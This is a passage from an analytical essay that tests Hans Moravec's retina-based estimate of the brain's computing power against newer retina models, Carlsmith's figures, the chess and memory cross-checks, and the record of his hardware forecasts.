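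*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes deep neural networks as the most successful models of neural responses in both the retina and the visual cortex. It also shows why this shared success is weak evidence that the two tissues work alike. One network correctly predicted how ganglion cells respond when a flash is missing from a regular series, and its structure suggested that the response came from different types of bipolar cell converging on one ganglion cell. But later research attributed the key role to an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

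Michael Berry, a Princeton neuroscientist, explains in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that finding prediction in a circuit as simple as the retina led him to hypothesize that the neocortex also computes predictions. He has begun to study the question in the visual cortex of mice. Even if he is right, that would not establish how much of this computation each tissue does.

Chichilnisky called the retina "a very reasonable null hypothesis" for what researchers will need to understand about the brain. He believed that researchers tend to make similar discoveries about the brain 20 to 40 years after making them about the retina. As an example, he said that retina researchers recognized the differences between cell types a couple of decades before those differences became a major subject in research on the cortex. He admitted that, as a retina expert, he was biased.

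Chichilnisky's hypothesis is about how detailed a model has to be, which is not quite Moravec's premise, because two tissues can need equally detailed models of each neuron and still need different amounts of computation per gram. He also warned that the necessary data on the retina did not yet exist and would take years to collect. The data are still incomplete in 2026, even for the anatomy. Ströh and colleagues have reconstructed almost a square millimeter of mouse retina, but people have so far checked only about a quarter of its roughly 100,000 bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells.

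### Carlsmith's weighting of the method

Carlsmith gave functional estimates less weight than his mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He doubted estimates of how much computation it takes to reproduce all of a tissue's functions, and he also saw problems specific to the part of the brain chosen. The retina's function is fairly clear, but it differs from the rest of the brain, and he found its low plasticity especially important. The visual cortex is more typical of the brain, and artificial networks can now recognize images about as well as people do. But researchers are less sure what the visual cortex does, so it is hard to say how much of its work such a network reproduces.

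The mechanistic method also assumes some uniformity, because Carlsmith allowed the same 1 to 100 FLOPs for a pulse at any synapse in the brain. But he started from an estimate of the number of pulses in the whole brain, so he did not have to assume that synapses are equally common or equally active everywhere. Moravec extrapolated from the retina, which makes up about one part in 11,000 of the brain. He chose it because researchers could reach and understand it, not because it was typical. This supports Carlsmith's preference, at least on representativeness.

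Moravec's estimate of 10^14 falls inside Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure, was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He cautioned that the experts he interviewed were not a representative sample, and that those willing to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than their colleagues were.

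## What newer models of the retina cost to run

The neural-network models that imply a figure 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second predict the signals of individual ganglion cells. Part of the difference arises because this is harder than finding edges and motion.

### Finding features or predicting firing

Moravec wanted a program to extract edges and motion from an image at about the same resolution and speed as the retina. This can be called the feature standard. Neuroscientists usually apply a stricter prediction standard, which requires a program to give the output of each ganglion cell for any image. Meister adopts this standard in his 2025 article, arguing that a model that predicts the ganglion cells' firing from the light on the photoreceptors has captured what the retina contributes to human vision.

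Suppose an edge moves into a ganglion cell's receptive field, and the cell fires five pulses 80 milliseconds later. A program meets the feature standard if it reports an edge at that place in the next image it processes. To meet the prediction standard, it must also get the delay and the number of pulses right.

Moravec's estimate was for programs that imitate assemblies of a thousand neurons, which he noted almost all nervous systems contain. In the retina, an assembly of this size includes about ten ganglion cells, and his figure allows each 1,000 instructions per second. A program that updated each cell's firing rate every 10 milliseconds would have only ten instructions per update, too few even to read the cell's inputs.

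Imitating whole assemblies also suits the retina less well than it suits the brain. A program can skip an assembly's internal signals if nothing outside the assembly depends on them. But every ganglion cell sends its own fiber to the brain, so each group of a thousand neurons in the retina sends out ten separate signals.

The appropriate standard depends on what will receive the output. An artificial retina like the one Chichilnisky is developing has to come close to the prediction standard, because it sends signals to a brain that already works with real ganglion cells. A robot's designers can choose both the program that replaces the retina and the programs that use its results, so edges and motion may be enough. Meister gives a reason to think that much of the retina's signal is dispensable. The cones can take in about 10^9 bits per second, while perception extracts only about ten, although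 a designer would still have to know which bits to keep.

The prediction standard needs a definition of success, because a retina does not respond in exactly the same way when shown the same movie twice. According to Open Philanthropy's notes from 2020, Baccus expected his field to accept a model that predicts each cell's response to a movie as well as the cell's response to one showing predicts its response to the next. The model would also have to capture the correlations between cells. He added that such scores don't measure what a signal means, so a model that failed to register a tiger in the bushes might lose only a tiny fraction of its score.

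### The salamander network

The best-documented model comes from Baccus's laboratory at Stanford. Maheswaranathan and colleagues described it in 2019 and published it in 2023 as *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. They recorded from the ganglion cells of tiger salamanders while showing the retinas photographs of natural scenes. Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) reused the recordings and described them in detail in *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*. The photographs jittered slightly, as an image does on a living retina, and once a second the view jumped to a new place or a new picture. The cells were silent in about 80 percent of 10-millisecond intervals. They tended to fire in short bursts, about 80 to 120 milliseconds after a change in the scene.

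The model is a convolutional neural network, which applies small filters at every position in an image. Each filter is a set of weights. The network multiplies the brightness values in a patch by these weights, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. Its input is 40 frames of 50 by 50 pixels, spaced 10 milliseconds apart, so it covers the last 0.4 seconds. Two layers of filters process this input, and a third layer combines their results into a firing rate for each ganglion cell.

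Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported a correlation above 0.7 between the predicted and recorded responses, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. The retina's responses to repeated showings correlated with each other at about 0.8, which was the ceiling for the model. Baccus put the model at 85 to 90 percent of that ceiling. His laboratory had not yet checked whether the model reproduced the correlations between cells, and had not really tested it in dim light or during rapid changes between bright and dim.

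Baccus and his colleagues also worked out how much computation the network needs. A filter 15 pixels wide fits into a row of 50 pixels at 36 positions, so each of the first layer's eight filters produces 36 by 36 results. The second layer's filters are 11 wide and fit at 26 positions in each row of those results. Every input to a filter takes one multiplication and one addition, and each result in the first two layers takes one more operation for the threshold.

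| Layer | Results to compute | Inputs to each result | Operations per 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 | 40 × 15 × 15 = 9,000 | 1.87 × 10^8 |
| Second | 8 × 26 × 26 = 5,408 | 8 × 11 × 11 = 968 | 1.05 × 10^7 |
| Output, for one ganglion cell | 1 | 5,408 | 1.1 × 10^4 |

The total is 1.97 × 10^8 operations every 10 milliseconds, or about 2 × 10^10 per second. The first layer accounts for 95 percent of it.

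This looks like an enormous amount for one cell, but almost all of the work is the same whichever cell the network is predicting. Each additional ganglion cell adds only 10,816 operations to an update. Baccus could imagine scaling the network up to 2,500 cells, one for each input pixel, and calculated that it would then take 22.4 billion operations per second. The cost per cell depends on how many cells share the first two layers:

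| Ganglion cells sharing the network | Operations per second for each cell | Operations per second for a million cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 676 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 2,500 | 9 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^12 |

The bottom row gives the usual figure for this model, about 10^7 operations per second for each cell and 10^13 for the retina.

### The primate network and the totals for the brain

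In 2017, Batty and colleagues published a model of primate ganglion cells that used a recurrent network, which can retain information about the recent past. Carlsmith estimated that running it takes about 10^8 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, or 10^14 FLOP/s for a million cells.

Carlsmith scaled these two models up to the whole brain and got 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The low end is the salamander network's 10^13 multiplied by 1,000, the smallest of his scaling ratios. The high end is the primate network's 10^14 multiplied by 1,000,000, the largest. Most of the range comes from the ratios, because the two retina figures differ only by a factor of ten.

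Carlsmith also cites a much lower figure from Sarpeshkar, who estimated that the retina performs at least 10^10 operations per second. That is about what a billion synapses would perform at 12 computations each per second. Even this minimum is ten times Moravec's figure. But Sarpeshkar counted events in the tissue, so his estimate does not show that a program using 10^10 operations per second could predict what the ganglion cells do.

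Carlsmith gave these totals little weight even among functional estimates, calling the retina networks "even weaker evidence" than estimates based on the visual cortex.

### Where the gap comes from

The salamander network performs about 9 million operations per second for each ganglion cell, about 9,000 times the 1,000 instructions per second that Moravec allowed. A factor of ten arises because the network updates 100 times per second instead of ten. The remaining factor of 900 arises because each update takes about 90,000 operations per cell, compared with his 100.

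The stricter task explains part of the second factor. An edge test needs one or two images, but a program that predicts the timing and strength of a burst needs the recent history of the scene. Dobek and colleagues trained a version of the network on 20 images of history instead of 40, and its correlation fell by about 0.04 in two sets of recordings and 0.09 in a third. Using 40 images nearly doubles the computation for that gain in accuracy.

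Even this network does not meet the strictest form of the prediction standard, because it predicts an average firing rate over 10 milliseconds rather than the time of each pulse. Baccus said it would be easy to add a step that generates pulses at random at the predicted rate. Real ganglion cells fire more regularly than a random generator would, so a good program would need a better one, but this could take little extra computation. At the 13,000 FLOP/s used earlier for a simple model neuron, a million ganglion cells would add about 10^10 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the network's total.

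Another part of the gap comes from how the network does its calculations. Its designers wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to minimize the number of operations. Carlsmith compared it with image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories, which process larger inputs with a similar amount of computation. By his figures, one classifier, ResNet-152, uses about 10^10 FLOPs per image. Classifying two images therefore takes as much computation as running the salamander network for one second, although the classifier's standard image has 20 times as many pixels as the network's input.

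This comparison overstates how wasteful the salamander network is. The network takes 40 images as input for each prediction, or 100,000 brightness values. ResNet-152 takes about 150,000 values for a standard color image, and it uses 50 times as many operations to classify that image as the salamander network uses for one prediction. The salamander network needs so much computation because it repeats the whole calculation 100 times per second, even though 39 of the 40 images are the same each time.

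A program could avoid much of the repetition if each filter were a fixed spatial pattern multiplied by a fixed time course. It would apply the 15 by 15 pattern once to each new image, using 450 operations, and store the result. Combining the last 40 stored results would take another 80 operations. A cell's surround tends to respond later than its center, so the filter might need two pairs of pattern and time course, for a total of 1,060 operations instead of 18,000.

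With this change, the network would need about 4.9 × 10^9 operations per second for 2,500 cells, roughly a fifth of the original total. More than half of those operations would be in the output layer, where every ganglion cell takes input from all 26 by 26 positions. If each cell took input from only the nearest 10 by 10 positions, the network would need about 10^6 operations per second per cell, or 10^12 for the retina. The trimmed network might predict less accurately, but the example suggests that programming could account for around a factor of ten in the gap.

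It remains uncertain how many cells can share the network's computation. Baccus's experiments typically involved 5 to 15 cells, so dividing the computation among 2,500 was an extrapolation. The salamander network also takes a fairly coarse image as input, in which each pixel covers a square of retina 50 micrometers on a side. At the density of the human foveal block, one pixel would cover about 55 ganglion cells.

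Scaling the salamander network by input instead gives a rough check. The human retina has 5 million cones, or 2,000 for each of the network's pixels. Two thousand copies of the network would need 4 × 10^13 operations per second, or about twice that if the copies overlapped enough to fill in the margins that the filters lose. This estimate is several times higher than 10^13 and close to the 10^14 calculated for the primate network.

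### Models from 2025 and 2026

The design from 2019 is still in use. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) analyze three-layer networks with eight filters in each of the first two layers and call them state of the art. According to Virgili and Marre, two layers are often enough to predict responses to flashed still images, but moving natural scenes seem to require at least three.

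Accuracy has improved modestly. In *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025) retrained the salamander network and obtained a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for a simpler 2016 network on the same recordings. They then changed the first layer so that it could multiply the brightness values of different pixels as well as add them, which raised the correlation to 0.75, against a ceiling of 0.80. In mouse cells that viewed a moving checkerboard, the same change raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.79.

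The number of added multiplications depends heavily on the size of the filter. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three successive images has 27 inputs, which can form 378 products of two values. A filter with the salamander network's 9,000 inputs could form about 40 million, so the method is practical only with small filters.

The amount of training data affected accuracy more than the new multiplications did. The unmodified salamander network's accuracy was 0.38 with 2 percent of the data and 0.72 with 90 percent. More recordings can therefore improve a model without adding operations, which supports Baccus's view that a fairly small network would probably be enough if researchers had unlimited data.

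Dobek and colleagues looked for smaller models. Their version of the salamander network had between 227,000 and 422,000 adjustable parameters, depending on the number of cells, and reached correlations of 0.57 to 0.59. The parameter counts fit a network with a first layer like the original's and a second layer with 16 filters instead of eight. Such a network takes about 2.1 × 10^8 operations per prediction, nearly as many as in 2019. It scored lower than it did in Azeglio and colleagues' study, which shows how much the results depend on the details of training and testing.

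Dobek and colleagues compared the larger network with networks that use differential equations to describe their units' activity. These had only 47,000 to 60,000 parameters and ran faster on the same graphics processor. Their correlations with the ganglion cells' firing were lower, between 0.47 and 0.57, because they were worse at predicting when firing would peak. But their average error in the firing rate was smaller, because the larger network often predicted peaks that were much too high. Which program predicts ganglion cells better can therefore depend on whether researchers measure correlation or average error.

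The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to the number of operations needed to run it, because some weights are used many more times than others. In the salamander network, each weight in the first layer is used at 1,296 positions, while each weight in the output layer is used only once.

A larger network isn't necessarily more accurate. In November 2026, Baccus's laboratory published a model of 36 mouse ganglion cells that takes in 30 images of 100 by 100 pixels and has 16 filters in each of its first two layers. If the filters are as large as the salamander network's, each prediction takes about 2 × 10^9 operations, ten times as many as that network needs. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.42 for this model, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings.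 The best cell reached 0.85, or 0.89 after correction, so results for the best cells can hide large errors in others. These scores do not show that enlarging the network made it worse, because the species and the movies differ from those in the salamander experiments.

*The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) gives better evidence that many cells can share a network. It describes a model of the signals that ganglion cells send to the midbrain. Shared layers extract features from a movie, and each output reads the features at its own location. The researchers tested the model on 17,272 units from ten recording sessions, or about 1,700 per session on average. The units are boutons, the swellings where a fiber makes synapses, and several can belong to one ganglion cell. Even so, the count per session is much closer to the 2,500 cells that Baccus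 imagined than to the 5 to 15 in his typical experiment.

Each additional output also takes few operations when it reads from one location. With eight features, it would take 16, compared with 10,816 in the salamander network. A model for every type of ganglion cell would probably need many more features, but even with a thousand, the output layer would take only 2,000 operations per cell.

In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained a model on natural movies to predict the scene about 100 milliseconds ahead, rather than to match recordings from the retina. Training also penalized the model for using too much energy. The model has a single layer of units that fire pulses, and each unit stands for one ganglion cell. It still predicted the responses of real ganglion cells in several species. Some of its units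 also responded to missing flashes, anticipated motion, or detected objects moving against a background, which are among the functions Moravec left out.

The units in this model also connect to each other, which could take a lot of computation at the scale of a whole retina. If each of a million units received input from all the others, there would be 10^12 connections. Updating them 100 times per second, at two operations each, would take 2 × 10^14 operations per second. But in the trained model, these connections supplied only 5.6 percent of the units' input. When Taylor and colleagues removed them, the firing rates barely changed, and the share of units that responded only to moving textures fell from 9.1 to 8.4 percent. A larger version would probably need only connections between nearby units.

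### Simpler formulas

Meister's article describes a formula that explains most of what researchers have observed in the retina and has a simpler structure than the networks. It has two steps:

B = sum of (K × light), over nearby points and recent moments

G = sum of (w × N(B)), over the bipolar cells that feed the ganglion cell

B is the signal of one bipolar cell, and K is the weight given to the light at each point and moment. N is a threshold that blocks negative signals, w is the strength of each connection, and G is the ganglion cell's response.

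The threshold lets the formula capture responses to fine patterns that simple addition would miss. Suppose a striped pattern shifts so that the light rises by 30 in front of one bipolar cell and falls by 30 in front of its neighbor. Without the threshold, the two changes cancel and the ganglion cell receives nothing. With it, the first cell passes on 30 and the second passes on zero, so the ganglion cell responds to a texture finer than its own receptive field.

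The cost of the second step appeared earlier, in the estimate of 3 × 10^10 operations per second for ganglion cells with 100 inputs each. That estimate left out the bipolar cells' own signals, which the first step supplies. Allow for 10 million bipolar cells that each respond to 100 cones over the last 40 moments. If K consists of one pattern in space and one course in time, each update takes 200 operations for the pattern and 80 for the time course:

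280 operations × 100 updates per second × 10^7 bipolar cells = 2.8 × 10^11 per second

The whole formula then takes about 3 × 10^11 operations per second. If the spatial pattern can differ at each of the 40 moments, an update takes 8,000 operations, and the total rises to 8 × 10^12. Meister adds separate terms for amacrine cells when a function requires them. Ten million amacrine cells with 100 inputs each would add another 3 × 10^11 operations per second.

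Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, simplified the calculation further. They recorded the responses of retinas from marmosets, a kind of small monkey, to natural movies with simulated eye movements. Their model leaves out bipolar cells. It calculates the average brightness in a ganglion cell's receptive field and how much the brightness varies from point to point, then combines the two numbers. In the striped example, the average change is zero but the variation is 30, so this model also predicts a response.

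The model outperformed one that used only the average, by an amount that varied with cell type. A standard model with separate subunits for the bipolar cells did no better. The study covered only four classes of ganglion cell, so the result may not hold for types that detect more specialized features.

If 20 types of ganglion cell each cover the retina once, 5 million cones supply an average of 100 inputs to each of the million ganglion cells. For each input, the model uses 80 operations to filter over 40 moments and about six more to calculate the average and the variation. At 100 updates per second, this comes to 8.6 × 10^5 operations per second for each ganglion cell, or 8.6 × 10^11 for the retina. Most of these operations are for filtering over time, and a program that stored running results could reduce their number.

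The table compares these figures with Moravec's. The entries for Meister and for Sridhar and colleagues are calculations from the structure of their models, using the assumptions above.

| Method | Retina (operations per second) | Multiple of Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, edge and motion detections | 10^9 | 1 |
| Sarpeshkar, minimum | 10^10 | 10 |
| Meister's formula, one spatial pattern | 3 × 10^11 | 300 |
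| Sridhar and colleagues, average and variation | 9 × 10^11 | 900 |
| Salamander network, trimmed | 10^12 | 1,000 |
| Meister's formula, changing spatial pattern | 8 × 10^12 | 8,000 |
| Salamander network, shared by 2,500 cells | 9 × 10^12 | 9,000 |
| Primate network | 10^14 | 100,000 |

A program that predicts ganglion cells' firing rates reasonably well could therefore need several hundred to a thousand times Moravec's figure, well below the 10,000 to 100,000 times estimated from the older networks. A factor of ten comes from the faster update rate, which Moravec's own standard may also require. Most of the rest comes from tracking the recent history of each point in the image, which a program that only detects edges and motion can leave out.

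## Moravec's cross-checks and his forecast of when hardware would suffice

Moravec supported his figure of 10^14 with two comparisons that don't use the retina. One compared the brain's computing power with that of a chess computer, and the other compared the brain's speed with its memory.

### The chess check

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Moravec worked out how fast a general-purpose computer would have to run to do the same thing. Deep Blue's 256 special-purpose chips examined 200 million chess positions per second, and programs on ordinary computers took about 16,000 instructions to examine one position:

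200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second

Deep Blue's computing power in chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Since Kasparov and Deep Blue were almost equally strong, Moravec concluded that the match supported the retina estimate.

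The check has two unknowns, the brain's total and Kasparov's efficiency, and the match gives only their product. Moravec had no measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. With his 1988 figure of 10^13 for the brain, the efficiency would have been about 1/3, which he could also have called plausible.

His other remarks suggest that the efficiency could be very low. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec described rational thinking, as in chess, as a skill less than 100,000 years old that people are not very good at "in an absolute sense". He also put a person's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* puts a person calculating with pencil and paper at about 10^-2 operations per second. If the brain's total is 10^14, people do arithmetic with an efficiency of about one part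 in 10^16. The efficiency for chess presumably lies between those for arithmetic and vision, but that range is very wide.

The check might still set a lower limit on the brain's computing power. If the brain's total were 10^12 instructions per second, Kasparov would have needed three times his whole brain's capacity to keep up with Deep Blue. But this holds only if playing chess that well requires as much computation as Deep Blue used, and later programs needed less. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is less than 320 MIPS, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rating.

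The phone's opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, so the tournament does not prove that the phone would have matched him. The table shows how Kasparov's efficiency would change if the phone had matched him.

| Brain (instructions per second) | Efficiency implied by Deep Blue | Efficiency implied by the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 3 (more than the whole brain) | 1/3,000 |
| 10^13 | 1/3 | 1/30,000 |
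| 10^14 | 1/30 | 1/300,000 |
| 10^15 | 1/300 | 1/3,000,000 |
| 10^16 | 1/3,000 | 1/30,000,000 |

With the phone as the standard, the chess check excludes only totals below 3.2 × 10^8, which is less than Moravec allowed for the retina alone. If he had kept his efficiency of 1/30, he would have estimated the whole brain at 10^10. The check therefore gives almost no support to 10^14 over any other figure in the table.

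### The memory check

For the second comparison, Moravec assumed that the brain keeps its memories mostly in its synapses, and that each synapse has enough distinguishable states to store one byte. A brain with 100 trillion synapses then holds 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. He had estimated its speed at 100 million MIPS, so it has one megabyte for each MIPS.

Computers had kept roughly the same ratio of memory to speed throughout their history. The earliest electronic machines held a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations per second, and by 1998 the largest supercomputers had reached a trillion of each. At this ratio, a computer needs about a second to run through its memory once. Moravec thought buyers maintained the ratio by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory.

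Sandberg, who disagreed with Moravec about the scaling ratio, thought that experience with modeling supported the figure of one byte per synapse. The weak point is therefore the ratio of memory to speed. Moravec's example is the early Macintosh, which ran at half a MIPS in every version he listed. The first had an eighth of a megabyte, and he called the version with four megabytes "intolerably slow". The ratio, expressed as a time constant, therefore ranged from a quarter of a second to eight seconds, a factor of 32, among machines that people bought and used. If a brain could vary as much, 10^14 bytes of memory would be compatible with any speed from about 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 instructions per second.

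Some machines lie far outside even this range. Moravec noted that video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras have many megabytes for each MIPS. A program that does the retina's job is a kind of video processor. To detect edges and motion, it must store the current image, the previous one and the results, which take about three megabytes for a million points at one byte each. Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS would give it 1,000 megabytes, so the rule is wrong by a factor of about 300 for the one piece of neural tissue whose work he had compared with a program.

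The agreement also depends on his choice of 10^14 synapses. With 10^15, the upper end of Carlsmith's range, the brain would need ten seconds to run through its memory. The memory check is better than the chess check because it starts from something researchers can count, but it cannot distinguish 10^13 from 10^14.

### Counting switches instead

Moravec's first estimate, 10^12 operations per second, did not use the retina either. He reached it by counting switching operations and, according to his 2004 memoir, wrote it up in 1974.

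In a 1976 essay, Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10 computer. He measured computing power by how much a machine's next state can surprise an observer, in bits per second. He counted 40 billion neurons, each either on or off, and calculated a total of 4 × 10^13 bits per second, which he repeated in 1978. In one microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out one of 32 instructions, with one of 16 internal registers and one of 262,144 memory locations. That is 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, which gives 27 million bits per second. Moravec reduced this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. The brain then equals roughly 5 million PDP-10s, which he rounded to "about a million".

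But Moravec counted every switch in the brain, while for the PDP-10 he counted only what a program could do with the switches. Elsewhere in the essay he supposed that the PDP-10's processor contained 100,000 devices, each able to change state in 100 nanoseconds, which makes 10^12 bits per second. On that count, the brain equals only 40 PDP-10s. Moravec acknowledged that much of the millionfold difference came from counting the two differently, since a general-purpose computer uses most of its switching to interpret its instructions.

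By 1998 Moravec was making this objection to all such counts, including Sandberg's 10^16 pulses per second between columns of cortical neurons. He wrote in the commentary by Hanson and others that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

The PDP-10 supports his argument. Its switches could in principle produce more than 100,000 times as many bits per second as its programs could, so an estimate of the machine's power based on its switches would have been too high by that factor. The same objection applies to Moravec's own figure of 10^12.

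Sandberg's count also depends on what a program has to track. His figure of 100 pulses per second on each link is far more than an average neuron sends, but a column of 100 neurons would send that many if each fired once a second. If a program could update each column's single state ten times per second and pass on only the result, the 10^14 links would take 10^15 instructions per second instead of 10^16.

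The 1974 and 1998 counts differ by a factor of 10,000, and the retina estimate falls exactly halfway between them in powers of ten. This is a coincidence and does not confirm the estimate, because neither count involves any task that the brain performs. The lower count treats a neuron as a single switch, and the higher one counts the links between groups of neurons.

### Dates and prices

Moravec made his first forecasts when he thought 10^12 would be enough. In 1974 he imagined connecting a million microprocessors in a project on the scale of the Apollo program, which would take ten years and a few billion dollars. In 1976 he forecast a much lower price. A small computer, somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, then cost about $1,000 in quantity, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that,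 so by 1986 $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million such machines.

This was badly wrong. By Moravec's own account, a computer with a few million MIPS, or a few times 10^12 instructions per second, still cost tens of millions of dollars in 1998. Microprocessors became cheaper quickly, but not a thousand times cheaper in a decade.

His later forecasts used a century of price data instead of a few years, and were much more accurate. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. (In 2004 Moravec remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000, and the date as 2020 or 2030.) By 1998 he had raised the target to 10^14, and he expected supercomputers to pass it within a decade and home computers to reach it before 2030.

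| Forecast made | Speed | Price or type of machine | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | About 1984 | Nobody funded the project |
| 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 | Missed by more than ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | Late 1990s | Reached by 1998 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | Reached by 2004, for about $6 million |
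| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | 2030 | Reached in 2017 by a graphics card |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Supercomputer | About 2008 | Reached, for about $30 million |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | Before 2030 | Reached in 2025 by a graphics card, allowing for inflation |

The $6 million machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech connected in 2004. The $30 million one was an IBM Blue Gene, which the Foresight Institute rated above 10^14. The relevant hardware in a personal computer is the graphics card, which has its own processor for drawing images and which researchers also use to run neural networks. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti performed about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s and cost $699 in 2017. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10^14. That price is equivalent to roughly $1,000 in 1998, although shops have often charged more.

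In 2020, Carlsmith gave a price of about $10,000 for the V100, a data-center chip with the same speed of 10^14 operations per second. The V100 reached that speed only in low-precision matrix arithmetic, whereas the 2025 card reaches it in ordinary single-precision arithmetic and runs several times faster at low precision.

The 1988 forecast of 10^13 operations for $1,000 was too cautious by about 13 years, although the essayist Gwern (2026) calls it "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*. The 1998 forecast was also slightly cautious. According to Moravec, Apple's new iBook cost $1,600 in 1999 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS for $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 required a 320,000-fold improvement, or about 18 doublings. If performance had continued to double every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, computers would have reached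 that level in 2017. To reach it in 2030, performance needed to double only every 20 months.

The first of two reservations about this success is that Moravec defined MIPS by the performance of general-purpose computers, while a graphics card is fast only when it can apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. An ordinary desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing three instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, executes 2.4 × 10^11 instructions per second, about 1/400 of what Moravec's estimate requires. Edge detection suits a graphics card very well because every point of the image needs the same operations, but a program full of decisions that depend on earlier decisions is poorly suited to one.

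In a 1998 comment, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen predicted that specialized chips might provide enough computing power for human-level AI before general-purpose processors did. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the job of one of Deep Blue's chess chips, so 256 of them would make a desktop computer equal to Deep Blue for less than $6,000. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI might already exist. Moravec replied that specialized hardware was sometimes worthwhile, citing "the graphics hardware now augmenting processors", but he thought the advantage might be fleeting because general-purpose processors would catch up. They did not catch up with graphics processors, which fulfilled his forecast of when hardware would suffice.

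The other reservation is that Moravec's 1998 forecast came true for speed but not for memory. He estimated that the machine needed 100 million megabytes, or 100,000 gigabytes, and the 2025 card has 32 gigabytes. The card can run through its whole memory in a third of a millisecond instead of a second, so its ratio of memory to speed is far below the one he thought buyers would maintain. At $3 per gigabyte, a typical price for ordinary computer memory in early 2025, 100,000 gigabytes would cost $300,000.

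### Whether hardware sets the pace

Moravec was interested in prices because he believed that slow computers had been holding AI back. In his 1976 essay, he wrote that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the available machinery made them impractical, which McCarthy called "simply false".

McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, makes an argument that is hard to answer. If a program's only problem is that it is too slow, someone can still run it and wait for the result. Moravec had estimated that 1.6 million PDP-10s could do the work of the human visual system at ten images per second. A single PDP-10 should then be able to process one image completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A KL-10, a newer model, would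 take 32,000 seconds, or less than nine hours. So if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it.

Moravec later argued in *Ripples and Puddles* that existing hardware could seem sufficient for reasoning, but that this view was "preposterous for sensing". The eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second, enough to overwhelm any computer of the time. This is a good reason why a robot could not see in real time, but it doesn't answer McCarthy, because a computer could process a stored photograph slowly.

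A better answer is that nobody can write such a program without trying a great many versions. The image classifier ResNet-152 shows how much more computing it can take to find a program than to run it. It uses about 10^10 FLOPs per photograph. If a PDP-10 could do one such operation per microsecond and had somewhere to store the network, it would classify a photograph in 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. That is well within McCarthy's limit, though ResNet-152 works on a smaller image than Moravec had in mind and only has to name what the image shows. But according to figures that Carlsmith cites, training the network took about 10^19 FLOPs, a billion times as many, which would have taken the PDP-10 more than 300,000 years.

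McCarthy was thus right that computers of the time could run a program that recognizes objects in photographs, and that nobody knew of such a program. But such a program was eventually found by a search that only much faster computers could carry out. McCarthy had allowed for something like this in his comments, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase in processing power that Moravec wanted.

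The economist Robin Hanson questioned the 1998 version of the argument. Moravec had claimed that AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because its researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS, and that it began to advance when they got faster machines. Individual AI programs had 30 MIPS available by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one that any researcher had. If it depended on the typical one, the field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the best one, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had used a computer faster than 1 MIPS before 1990.

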